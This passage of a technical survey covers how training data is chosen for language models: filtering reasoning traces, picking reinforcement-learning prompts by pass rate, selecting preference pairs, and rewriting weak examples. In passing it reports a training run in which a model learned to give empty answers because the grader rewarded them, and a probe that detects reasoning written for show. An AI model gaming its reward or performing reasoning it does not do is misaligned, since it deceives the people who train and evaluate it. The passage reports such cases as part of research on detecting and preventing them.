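For mathematics, where correctness is easiest to define, both correctness filters did worse than keeping a random half of the data. They also did worse for science, but slightly better for coding. No filter clearly beat keeping everything, so the final pipeline has no answer filter.

A likely reason is that the teacher fails most often on the hardest problems, so removing its failures shifts the set towards easier questions and partly reverses the effect of the question filter. A trace with a wrong answer may also contain many useful steps, and the checker makes mistakes. In another experiment in *OpenThoughts*, GPT-4o-mini wrote tests for the Python code in a set of answers. A student trained on 16,000 examples filtered with these tests solved 36.0% of LiveCodeBench's programming problems, compared with 38.5% for one trained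 on 16,000 random examples.

The result may not hold for larger students. The project's earlier dataset of 114,000 examples contained only verified answers to its mathematics, coding and puzzle questions. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 41.9 when trained on it and 45.0 when trained on an unverified version. A 32-billion-parameter student did better with the verified set, averaging 64.5 compared with 62.1 for the unverified one. Perhaps a stronger model benefits less from extra worked problems and is harmed more by imitating errors, but two pairs of runs are too few to establish that.

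Removing long traces lowered scores much more than leaving errors in. A student trained on 12,000 traces, with an average length of about 11,600 tokens, averaged 51.4 on four benchmarks. Dropping every trace longer than 8,192 tokens lowered that average to 42.3, and a limit of 2,048 tokens lowered it to 34.2. These filters also shrank the dataset and probably removed the hardest problems, so length alone may not explain the drop.

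### The best solver was not the best teacher

The last step compared three teachers. DeepSeek-R1 outscores QwQ-32B by 9 points on CodeElo, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, three benchmarks of coding and science. Yet Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B:

| Teacher | Coding questions | Mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
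| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

QwQ-32B and the student both come from the Qwen family, so QwQ-32B's traces may simply be more familiar to the student, in line with the GRAPE result described earlier. Students trained on Phi-4-reasoning-plus's answers to coding questions scored only 0.5 on coding benchmarks, which looks more like a formatting failure than poor reasoning. A developer can't identify a good teacher by its benchmark scores alone, but can test each candidate in a small trial, which takes little compute compared with the full run.

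### s1 and LIMO: a thousand hard problems

Early in 2025, two projects reported that about a thousand traces could produce a strong reasoning model. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with 59,029 questions and used Gemini to write a trace for each. They removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581, then dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, which left 24,496. Of the final 1,000 questions, 384 came from sources they already trusted. They chose the rest by repeatedly picking a subject at random and then a question from that subject, favouring long traces.

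They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the result, s1K, and compared it with other selections. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a school mathematics competition, MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
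| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

s1K matched the full pool within the margin of error and took 7 GPU hours of training instead of 394. Its lead over random selection is less certain. On AIME it amounts to four problems, and on GPQA Diamond the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. There was also only one random draw. A grader judged just 53.6% of the solutions in s1K to be correct, which fits the finding that answer filters add little.

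In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) filtered more strictly, starting from tens of millions of problems. They removed those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved within four attempts. A stronger reasoning model then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and they kept the 2,125 that it solved one to three times. Three reasoning models wrote solutions, which the researchers scored with a formula that gave 30% of the weight to length, 20% to words such as "check", 25% to tentative words such as "perhaps" and 25% to connectives such as "therefore". A solution can score well on this formula even if none of its checks are sound. The researchers took the highest-scoring solution to each problem and kept the top 800.

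Training on these 800 examples raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 63.3%. Training on 114,000 examples from the OpenThoughts project gave 50.2%, and 100,000 from NuminaMath gave 6.5%. NuminaMath contains ordinary worked solutions, so its low score reflects the type of response more than the selection. None of these sets is a random draw from LIMO's pool, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of LIMO's selection. The scores also depend on the test procedure, since Muennighoff and colleagues measured the same model before this training at 26.7% on the same 30 problems.

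An experiment in the first version of LIMO better isolates the effect of problem choice. DeepSeek-R1 solved three sets of 500 problems of increasing difficulty, and the researchers trained a student on each. The student trained on the hardest set reached 51.5% on AIME 2024, a 16-point improvement from changing only the problems. The hardest set consisted of past AIME problems, so their resemblance to the test may explain part of the improvement, though that student also did best on MATH500.

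### What the small sets owe to the base model

To explain their results, both projects argue, much as LIMA did, that the model acquired the ability in pretraining and that a few examples bring it out. LIMO provides the clearest evidence. Ye and colleagues trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on the same 817 examples from their first version. Qwen2.5, whose pretraining included more and better mathematics, scored 57.1% on AIME 2024, while the older Qwen1.5 scored 10.0%. The examples did not make up for the older model's weaker pretraining.

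Small datasets are not enough to get the most out of a strong model either. The s1 model reached 56.7% on AIME 2024 when the researchers made it reason for longer, but a DeepSeek model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, reached 72.6%. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, an updated s1 set and their own data, and their own data gave better results across dataset sizes. On many benchmarks, scores kept rising up to about a million examples. Their final model, trained on 1.2 million, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025. The first LIMO model, which has more than four times as many parameters, scored 44.6%, according to the project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025).

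The choice of teacher also matters when the training set is small. The OpenThoughts researchers kept the problems in s1K but replaced the Gemini traces with traces from other models. The student's GPQA Diamond score rose from 59.6 to 63.6 with traces from DeepSeek-R1, and fell to 51.5 with traces from Claude 3.7.

### Choosing prompts for reinforcement learning by pass rate

Reinforcement learning needs prompts but no stored responses, because the model being trained writes its own attempts and a checker rewards them. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at each prompt and learns from the differences between them. If attempt i gets reward r_i, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

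$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a typical setup, with eight attempts per prompt and rewards scaled this way.

Suppose two of the eight attempts are right and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from comparing the eight attempts, even though each may be thousands of tokens long.

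If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

The chance that eight sampled responses to a prompt include both passes and failures is 99% at a pass rate of 50%, 57% at 90% and only 8% at 1%. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) reports that developers routinely discard tasks that a model always or never solves. They can do this before training, by measuring the starting model's pass rates, or during training, by dropping groups of responses that all pass or all fail. A filter applied only before training goes out of date as the model improves, because a prompt the model never solved at first may become useful later.

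Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* that a pass rate near 50% is best. One of their reasons is that a group of eight attempts with k successes contains k(8 − k) pairs of a right and a wrong attempt, which is 16 pairs for four successes but only 7 for one or seven. Another is that the sum of the squared advantages is largest at an even split, but this holds only if the advantages are not divided by σ. If they are, the sum is 8 in every mixed group.

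To test the idea, they moved groups with lopsided success rates towards 50%. If only one or two of the eight attempts succeeded, the model tried again from partway through a successful attempt. If six or seven succeeded, it tried again from partway through a failed one. On SWE-bench Verified, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the baseline's best level in 66 hours instead of 133, and its peak score rose from 27.4% to 29.5%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the speedup was 1.55 times. The baseline already dropped groups with zero or eight successes, so the experiment supports aiming for a success rate near 50% but doesn't measure the benefit of dropping those groups.

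The exact range seems to matter less. *QUBRIC* (2026) compares three pass-rate ranges for open-ended requests, where a grader scores the responses against a rubric. The comparison uses Arena-Hard, with separate scores for hard and creative requests, and PLawBench, a legal benchmark.

| Pass rate of prompts | Prompts | Arena-Hard, hard | Arena-Hard, creative | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
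| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

Training on the hardest range of prompts gave the worst Arena-Hard result, but that range also had fewer than half as many prompts as the others. Every run used some filter, so this comparison also doesn't show how much filtering improves on training with all prompts. The argument for removing the easiest and hardest prompts is mainly arithmetic, and it is strong when the reward is simply right or wrong.

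The same principle can apply to tasks with no clear pass or fail. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), the report on a model that converts document pages into structured text, describes a reward that can take any value on a scale, so the developers keep the prompts whose attempts differ most in reward.

Pass rates count only final answers, so they cannot separate sound reasoning from reasoning written for show. *Drop the Act* (2026) proposes correcting for this within each group of attempts, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate how performative the reasoning is. If a correct attempt scores above a set threshold, its reward and advantage are both set to zero. This can make a group useful for training again when all its attempts are correct. For example, if three of eight correct attempts score above the threshold, the mean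 reward drops to 0.625, and the other five each get an advantage of about 0.77.

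## How should preference pairs be chosen?

Selecting a preference pair means judging how good the chosen response is, how good the rejected one is, and how large the gap between them is. On a ten-point scale, a pair scored 9 and 7 has the same gap as a pair scored 4 and 2, but a 4 is a poor example of a preferred response. A pair scored 9 and 2 has as good a chosen response as the first pair, but almost any model can already tell its two responses apart. Published methods disagree most about the gap, with one keeping only pairs with a large gap and another only pairs with a small one.

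### What a wrong label or a tie does in training

Write m for the margin g(y_w) − g(y_l) in the DPO loss, so that the loss for a pair is −log σ(m). The strength of the pair's push on the model is then

$$-\frac{dL}{dm} = \sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At the start of training, m is zero for every pair, so every pair pushes the model with a strength of 0.5. Suppose the model then learns from many pairs to prefer accurate answers. A correctly labelled pair might reach m = 2, with a strength of 0.12, while a similar pair with its labels swapped would be at m = −2, with a strength of 0.88. The mislabelled pair would then push the model about seven times as hard as the correct one, in the opposite direction.

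If a share ε of otherwise similar pairs has swapped labels, the average loss is lowest at

$$m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The margin settles at 2.2 when 10% of the labels are wrong and at 0.4 when 40% are wrong. Wrong labels therefore weaken the learned preference, and reverse it only when they outnumber the correct ones.

The loss contains no term for how much better the preferred response is, so a near-tie counts as much as a clear win. If the two responses are almost identical word for word, their gradients nearly cancel and the pair has little effect. If they are equally good but worded differently, the update is full-sized and rewards incidental differences, such as length or a friendly opening. These effects may cancel out over many pairs, but not if the grader breaks ties with a consistent bias.

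In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of ties and reversed labels in a simple setting, where they defined quality as the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per response.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Sections after training |
|---|---|---|---|
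| SFT | 3 sections | none | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO, tied | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |
| DPO, reversed | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |

Tied pairs changed almost nothing, and pairs with reversed labels taught the opposite behaviour. The model that reached 81.1 overshot, turning nearly every word into a heading. This happened because DPO pushes the model towards whatever distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one, and keeps pushing after the model has matched the chosen response.

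The effects were much smaller with answers to ordinary requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model raised the average to 64.3, while training it with the same labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2.

### Best against worst: the LLM-jp-4 recipe

Developers commonly sample several answers to a prompt, score them, and pair the best with the worst. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues did this for the LLM-jp-4 models. Each SFT model wrote four answers per prompt, and an LLM grader, gpt-oss-120b, scored their helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. The developers kept the pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. Here is how those rules treat three sets of scores:

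| Scores | Top score above 6? | Gap at least 2? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 6, 4 | yes | yes, 5 | keep, with 9 chosen and 4 rejected |
| 6, 5, 5, 4 | no | yes, 2 | drop |
| 8, 8, 8, 7 | yes | no, 1 | drop |

The minimum top score keeps the model from learning to prefer a mediocre answer, and the minimum gap removes pairs where a small grading error could reverse the labels. When several answers share the top score, the recipe picks one at random. When several share the lowest score, it uses up to two of them, so one prompt can produce two pairs. It also drops a pair if one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, which limits how much the model can learn about length alone. For safety prompts, the grader uses a scale of 1 to 5, and the top score must be above 3 with a gap of at least 1.

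These rules left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The number of usable pairs varied with how long the model reasoned before answering. On a set of Japanese mathematics problems, the smaller model produced 2,251 usable pairs at low reasoning effort and 478 at high effort, probably because longer reasoning made its four answers more alike in quality.

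A minimum gap of 2 points is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because taking the highest- and lowest-scored of four answers also selects for large grader errors. If the grader's errors had a standard deviation of one point, the highest and lowest scores among four equally good answers would differ by about two points on average, so many ties would be counted as clear wins.

### RIP: a bad rejected response as a sign of a bad prompt

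Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, instead set an upper limit on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. They reason that a vague or broken prompt forces the model to guess, so its answers vary widely and some are poor. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), therefore drops the prompt altogether when the rejected response is poor or the gap is large.

They tested RIP on 20,000 opening messages from WildChat. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each, the ArmoRM reward model scored them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. RIP kept a prompt only if its rejected response was above the median in both reward and length and the reward gap between the two responses was below the median. The table shows results on three LLM-judged tests after DPO. The third, WildBench, has 1,024 difficult requests from real users.

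| Training data | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| Unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Low IFD removed | 9,902 | 47.6 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
| Prompts an LLM grader called useful | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| RIP without the gap limit | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

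RIP beat both the full unfiltered data and unfiltered sets of matching size on all three tests. Nearly all of the gain came from the limits on the rejected response, and the gap limit added only 0.1 to 0.8 points. On the human-rated HelpSteer2 data, the best version of the filter used only the rejected response's length. It kept half of the 10,161 prompts and raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.2 to 34.6. RIP also worked with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose Arena-Hard score was 82.9 with filtering and 70.5 without.

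Filtering with RIP cut the share of prompts that two large models classed as low quality from 22.9% to 8.9%. It also removed almost every unsafe prompt, because refusals tend to be short and get low rewards. The model can therefore learn little from the filtered pairs about when to refuse.

To test whether the prompts or the pairing caused the problem, Yu and colleagues kept all 20,000 prompts but used an answer at the 25th percentile, instead of the worst one, as the rejected response. This narrowed the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The AlpacaEval score didn't improve (48.2), and they conclude that bad prompts are the main problem. But the change produced more than half of RIP's gain on the other two tests, with 40.7 on Arena-Hard and 44.5 on WildBench, so very poor rejected responses seem to do some harm even when the prompt is sound.

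In another version of RIP, Llama-3.1-405B graded each answer from 0 to 10 ten times, and the average became the answer's score. The best filter required the rejected answer to score at least 8 and the chosen answer to score at most 1 point higher. It raised the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 44.3. No pair could pass both this filter and LLM-jp-4's. For the answers scored 9, 7, 6 and 4, RIP would drop the prompt that LLM-jp-4 keeps. For answers scored 9, 8, 8 and 8, LLM-jp-4 would drop the pair, while RIP would keep it if the rejected answer was long enough.

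### Selective DPO: pairs that are too hard for the student

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, estimate how hard each pair is for the student before training on it. Their method, Selective DPO, has four steps:

1. Split the pairs at random into two halves, and train a copy of the student on each half with DPO.
2. Compute each pair's DPO loss under the copy that didn't train on it.
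3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the three losses.
4. Train the student on the pairs with the lowest average loss, from easiest to hardest.

Training the six copies takes about as much compute as three ordinary DPO runs on the full data. A loss above 0.69 (the value of −log σ(0)) means a copy ranks the pair in the wrong order. The method therefore removes pairs whose labels the model can't predict from the rest of the data.

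The table compares DPO on all of UltraFeedback with DPO on the easiest half. The last row averages GSM8K and five other benchmarks with fixed answers.

| Test | Mistral-7B, all pairs | Mistral-7B, easiest half | Llama-3-8B, all pairs | Llama-3-8B, easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K | 30.40 | 14.48 | 54.81 | 48.75 |
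| Fixed-answer average | 60.50 | 58.41 | 66.15 | 64.83 |

The judged scores rose and the fixed-answer scores fell. The size of the judged gains is uncertain because the DPO baseline figures come from an earlier paper with its own settings. But easier pairs also gave better results in runs with matched settings, for four models on two datasets, with ArmoRM as the judge.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the fall in Mistral's GSM8K score. The filter often removes mathematics pairs because they are difficult, and the model began to give correct answers in a conversational style that the test doesn't accept. A small change in the threshold can decide whether the filter helps or harms. Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% brought the GSM8K score back to 28.58 and raised the average to 62.07, above the result for all pairs.

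One argument against using hard pairs is that they exceed the capacity of the model being trained. The best evidence offered for this comes from Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which did best when trained on the easiest 64%, 71% and 81% of a smaller dataset, respectively, so the larger models could use harder pairs.

Wrong labels could also explain this, since mislabelled pairs have a high loss too. To test this, the researchers swapped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and the results didn't improve. This rules out only that most of those labels were wrong. If 30% had been wrong, swapping all of them would have left 70% wrong. Using ArmoRM to choose which labels to swap is a better test, and it raised Mistral's AlpacaEval score only from 15.1 to 15.4. Still, some of the hardest pairs are clearly mislabelled. In one, the user asks for punctuation in a short title.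 The rejected response adds it, while the chosen one goes on to describe the coast of Alaska.

### Delta learning: weak responses with a useful difference

LLM-jp-4's limit on the top score assumes that a chosen response has to be good. Geng and colleagues argue that it only has to be better than the rejected one, even if it is worse than what the student model could write itself. They call this the delta learning hypothesis.

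They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and its original 271,000 prompts. The official recipe takes responses from strong models and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. They instead took every chosen response from Qwen2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen2.5 1.5B, without a grader. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.8 |
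| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 57.2 |
| + DPO, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| + DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| + DPO, official Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The student ended almost six points above the model that wrote its chosen responses. The tie between the weak pairs and the official ones doesn't depend on an LLM judge, because both average 66.1 on the ten benchmarks with fixed answers or rules that a program can check. By contrast, SFT on responses from each Qwen model improved the student only if that model was stronger than the student.

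Model size was a good substitute for a grader. GPT-4o's labels matched those based on model size 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave a score of 62.9. The method also worked on another model, OLMo 2 7B, where it did about as well as the official pairs (55.0 against 54.8).

A mathematical argument explains how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Represent each model as a direction, and let α be the cosine of its angle with the direction θ* of a perfect model. Training pushes the student toward the better teacher θ_c and away from the worse one θ_r. For vectors of length 1,

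$$(\theta_c - \theta_r)\cdot\theta^{*} = \alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

If the teachers have α = 0.3 and 0.1, the push has a component of 0.2 toward the perfect model, even if the student's α is already 0.6. The teachers' errors could still outweigh this by reinforcing the student's own, but that is unlikely in high dimensions. The proof covers a simple linear classifier and a simplified loss, so it is only an analogy for language models.

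Geng and colleagues tested how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses has to be. They trained students on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered little once it matched that of the student's own.

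Pairing responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse than it had been before DPO. During training, the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable, which the DPO loss allows because it depends only on the difference between the two. When both responses are much better than what the student would write, making both less likely may unteach good behaviour.

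### Why the findings conflict

RIP favors small gaps and delta learning needs a large enough one, but these requirements partly concern different quantities. In the WildChat experiment, one model wrote all the answers, so an unusually large gap is evidence about the prompt. The 0.55 in delta learning is an average over a dataset in which the two responses come from different models. Dropping the few prompts with the widest gaps could still improve a dataset that reaches that average.

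The gap between the best and worst answers also depends on how many are sampled. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 64 answers are on average about 4.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.1 for four answers. A gap that is small for 64 samples may therefore be large for four. RIP's gain over unfiltered data shrank as the number of answers fell from 64 to 8.

Averaging the grades also makes a gap of a given size more reliable. If the grader's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of one point, the error in the difference between two single grades has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 0.45 for the difference between two averages of ten grades. A one-point gap between averages is then more reliable than a two-point gap between single grades.

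The prompts differ as well. WildChat contains story fragments and code pasted without a request, so a terrible answer is often a sign of a terrible prompt. LLM-jp-4 mostly uses prompts from its SFT datasets, where a terrible answer is more likely to be an ordinary mistake that the model can learn to avoid.

A preference pair's difficulty is separate from the score gap between its two responses. Gao and colleagues found that the gaps in ArmoRM and GPT-4 scores overlapped heavily across easy, medium and difficult pairs, so setting a limit on the gap won't reliably remove the pairs that Selective DPO removes.

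Some methods combine a filter with a change to the training loss. *DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts which tokens are more common in chosen than in rejected responses, and keeps the 5% of pairs where the model's predictions fit this pattern least. Training on these pairs with DPO raised an average reward score from 57.72 to 61.60. But the method also adds the same token pattern to the loss, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the filter contributed.

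### Choosing pairs during training

In online DPO, the model writes new responses as it trains and a grader labels them. Active selection tries to choose the most informative pairs to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares one such method with random selection, using the same number of labels. The active method picks the prompts where the model is least certain what to write, and then the pairs with the largest margin, positive or negative. The DPO loss implies that the model has either already learned these pairs or confidently ranks them in the wrong order.

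The table shows results for harmlessness training, averaged over three seeds. The win rate is against the SFT model, with the grader also acting as judge. The accuracy change is measured on seven standard benchmarks.

| Grader | Student | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.20 | −0.78 |
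| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.30 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.33 | +0.79 |

Random selection had the higher win rate in five of the six comparisons. Active selection preserved accuracy slightly better with GPT-5-mini, but each cycle of selection and training took 20.2 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current model are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well. They tested students of up to 7 billion parameters and only one active method, so a method that selects for diversity might do better.

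Active selection did help when training was unstable. With Beaver, a reward model trained for safety, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.55 points of accuracy under random selection and none under active selection. Results varied widely across the random runs, which suggests that some collapsed and others did not. In one collapse, the model's average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero while its win rate rose from 50% to over 70%. The grader was rewarding empty answers, which no method of choosing pairs can prevent.

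### Curating pairs for reward models

In the results above, the grader's quality matters at least as much as the choice of pairs, and a reward model's quality depends on its own training pairs. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) used about 80,000 curated pairs from public datasets. Its successor, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), started with 40 million pairs and trained on a curated 26 million. People verified some of the labels, and language models used those as a guide to curate the rest.

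This kind of curation focuses mainly on making the labels correct. That suits a reward model, which has to rank close answers as well as obviously different ones. Removing every pair with a small gap would leave the model untrained on the comparisons a grader is most likely to get wrong.

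## Can weak examples be rewritten instead of removed?

A weak response is often paired with a useful instruction, which is lost if the example is removed. Developers can instead use a language model to improve the response, then train on the new version. Several experiments have produced better models this way. But the rewriter is usually stronger than the model that wrote the original response, so part of the gain may come from training on a stronger model's output. Simple rewriting can also fail. When researchers rewrote low-scoring examples one at a time, models trained on the results did worse than models trained on a random selection of the original examples.

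### ReAlign: a format for each task

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reformatted Alignment*, introduced ReAlign, which changes the layout of a response while trying to keep its content. It has three steps:

1. Define the formats. The researchers divided requests into 46 tasks, such as writing emails, correcting code and solving mathematics puzzles, and described a good layout for each one. A classifier, which was right on 78% of test questions, assigns every instruction to a task.
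2. Retrieve evidence. For five tasks that depend on facts, such as open questions and fact checking, ReAlign runs a Google search and keeps up to five snippets.
3. Rewrite the response. GPT-3.5 Turbo first decides whether the format suits the request. If it does, the model rewrites the response to follow the format and use any evidence.

ReAlign doesn't rewrite responses for some tasks, including stories and poems. It also keeps the original response if the rewrite is less than half as long, if only one of the two versions contains code, or if the rewritten answer to an exam question lacks the correct result.

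One instruction asks how many three-digit numbers below 500 have at least two digits the same. In condensed form, the two responses are:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| A single paragraph. There are 4 × 10 × 10 = 400 three-digit numbers below 500. Of these, 4 × 9 × 8 = 288 have no repeated digit, so the answer is 400 − 288 = 112. | Five headed parts. The analysis describes what to count, the solution gives the steps as a numbered list, and the explanation covers details such as why the first digit can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The result is 112, and the conclusion repeats it. |

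Fan and colleagues rewrote every training solution in two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH. LLaMA-2-13B answered 46.77% of GSM8K's test questions correctly after training on the original GSM8K solutions and 56.63% after training on the rewritten ones. Training on rewritten rather than original solutions from MATH, which contains competition problems, raised the model's GSM8K score from 14.48% to 25.17%, but raised its MATH test score only from 6.14% to 7.14%.

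The effect on open-ended requests was smaller. The researchers applied ReAlign to three general datasets, where it changed 16–30% of the responses, and trained two models on each. AlpacaEval win rates rose in all six cases, by 1.4 to 4.0 points. However, GPT-3.5 both rewrote the training data and judged the AlpacaEval answers, so shared preferences may explain some of the gain. GPT-4 assigned the MT-Bench scores, which rose by 0.02 to 0.41 points in five cases and fell slightly in the sixth. Rewriting 5% of the Alpaca dataset gave about two thirds of the improvement in chat scores. This fits the earlier finding that models learn formatting from very few examples.

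### Merging low-scoring examples

*Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* starts from examples that a quality filter would drop. GPT-4o-mini scored a pool of 300,932 examples, and the researchers corrected the scores with DS². They then excluded examples that depend on exact layout, such as tables and code, which left 123,786 examples with scores of 0 to 2.

The method builds each new example out of two or more old ones. It groups near-duplicates and keeps a few from each group. GPT-4o-mini then works through pairs of examples:

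1. It lists the key terms in both examples and classifies their subjects as the same, related or unrelated.
2. It writes three new examples, each with a different strategy for combining the pair. The strategies depend on how the subjects are related.
3. It checks each draft for missing key terms, an unclear question, missing context and an inadequate answer. Fixed rules match the faults it finds to a repair instruction, such as one to work in the missing terms, and the model writes a new draft.
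4. It checks the response again for a direct answer and for irrelevant material, and repairs it in the same way.

Steps 3 and 4 each allow up to three versions. If none passes, the method keeps the one with the fewest faults, so a version that fails the checks can still enter the training set.

This produced 54,888 examples. The table compares them with selections of the same size from the low-scoring pool. Scores are averages over five benchmarks, or four for Qwen.

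| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 123,786 low-scoring examples | 45.7 | 51.8 | 65.2 |
| Random selection | 48.3 | 54.7 | 66.9 |
| Longest examples | 42.7 | 57.0 | 65.8 |
| DS² | 48.5 | 55.8 | 66.6 |
| LESS | 49.7 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| Each example rewritten separately | 46.1 | 52.7 | 61.9 |
| Merged in one step, without checks | 45.6 | 51.9 | 62.4 |
| Merged with checks and repairs | 52.2 | 57.4 | 69.3 |
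| All 131,247 high-scoring examples | 50.3 | 56.0 | 68.0 |

The full method beat random selection by 2.4 to 3.9 points and did better than every selection method tested. However, it beat selecting the longest examples by only 0.4 points with Llama, and most of the baseline results come from single runs. A developer would normally keep the high-scoring examples too, and adding all the merged examples to them raised the average by 0.9 points for Mistral, 1.7 for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen.

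Rewriting each example separately did worse than random selection with all three students, even though GPT-4o-mini did the writing there too. Research on pretraining data also gives mixed evidence on whether rewriting can make up for weak source text. In *From Data to Device* (2026), rewritten German web text of low educational value trained a model about as well as text that was better to begin with. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) reports that rewriting Portuguese text improved a 7-billion-parameter model by 3.4 points when the source text was good, but by only 0.5 when it was weak.

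### Deciding which rewrites to accept

A rewrite can be worse than the original, so some methods include an acceptance test. In *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the test uses the student's own predictions. ChatGPT criticises an example and then writes a new instruction and response. The method keeps whichever version has the higher instruction-following difficulty (IFD) for the student. ChatGPT next rewrites the response alone, and a second score, reversed IFD, decides whether to accept it:

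$$\text{r-IFD}(x,y) = \exp\bigl(L(x \mid y') - L(x)\bigr)$$

Here L(x) is the student's average loss on the instruction, and y′ is the response placed inside a request to guess the instruction. Suppose the loss on the instruction is 3.0 without a response, 2.4 after the old response and 2.1 after the new one. Reversed IFD then falls from 0.55 to 0.41, and the method accepts the new response because it makes the instruction easier to guess. This check partly makes up for a weakness of IFD, which can give high scores to responses that don't match their instructions.

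Finally, the method drops every example that kept its old response. This left 46,325 of the 70,000 examples in WizardLM. Human evaluators compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained on these with the original WizardLM model on 108 instructions, and the new model had 57 wins, 23 ties and 28 losses. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the new model with several alternatives:

| Alternative training data | Wins for full method | Ties | Losses |
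|---|---|---|---|
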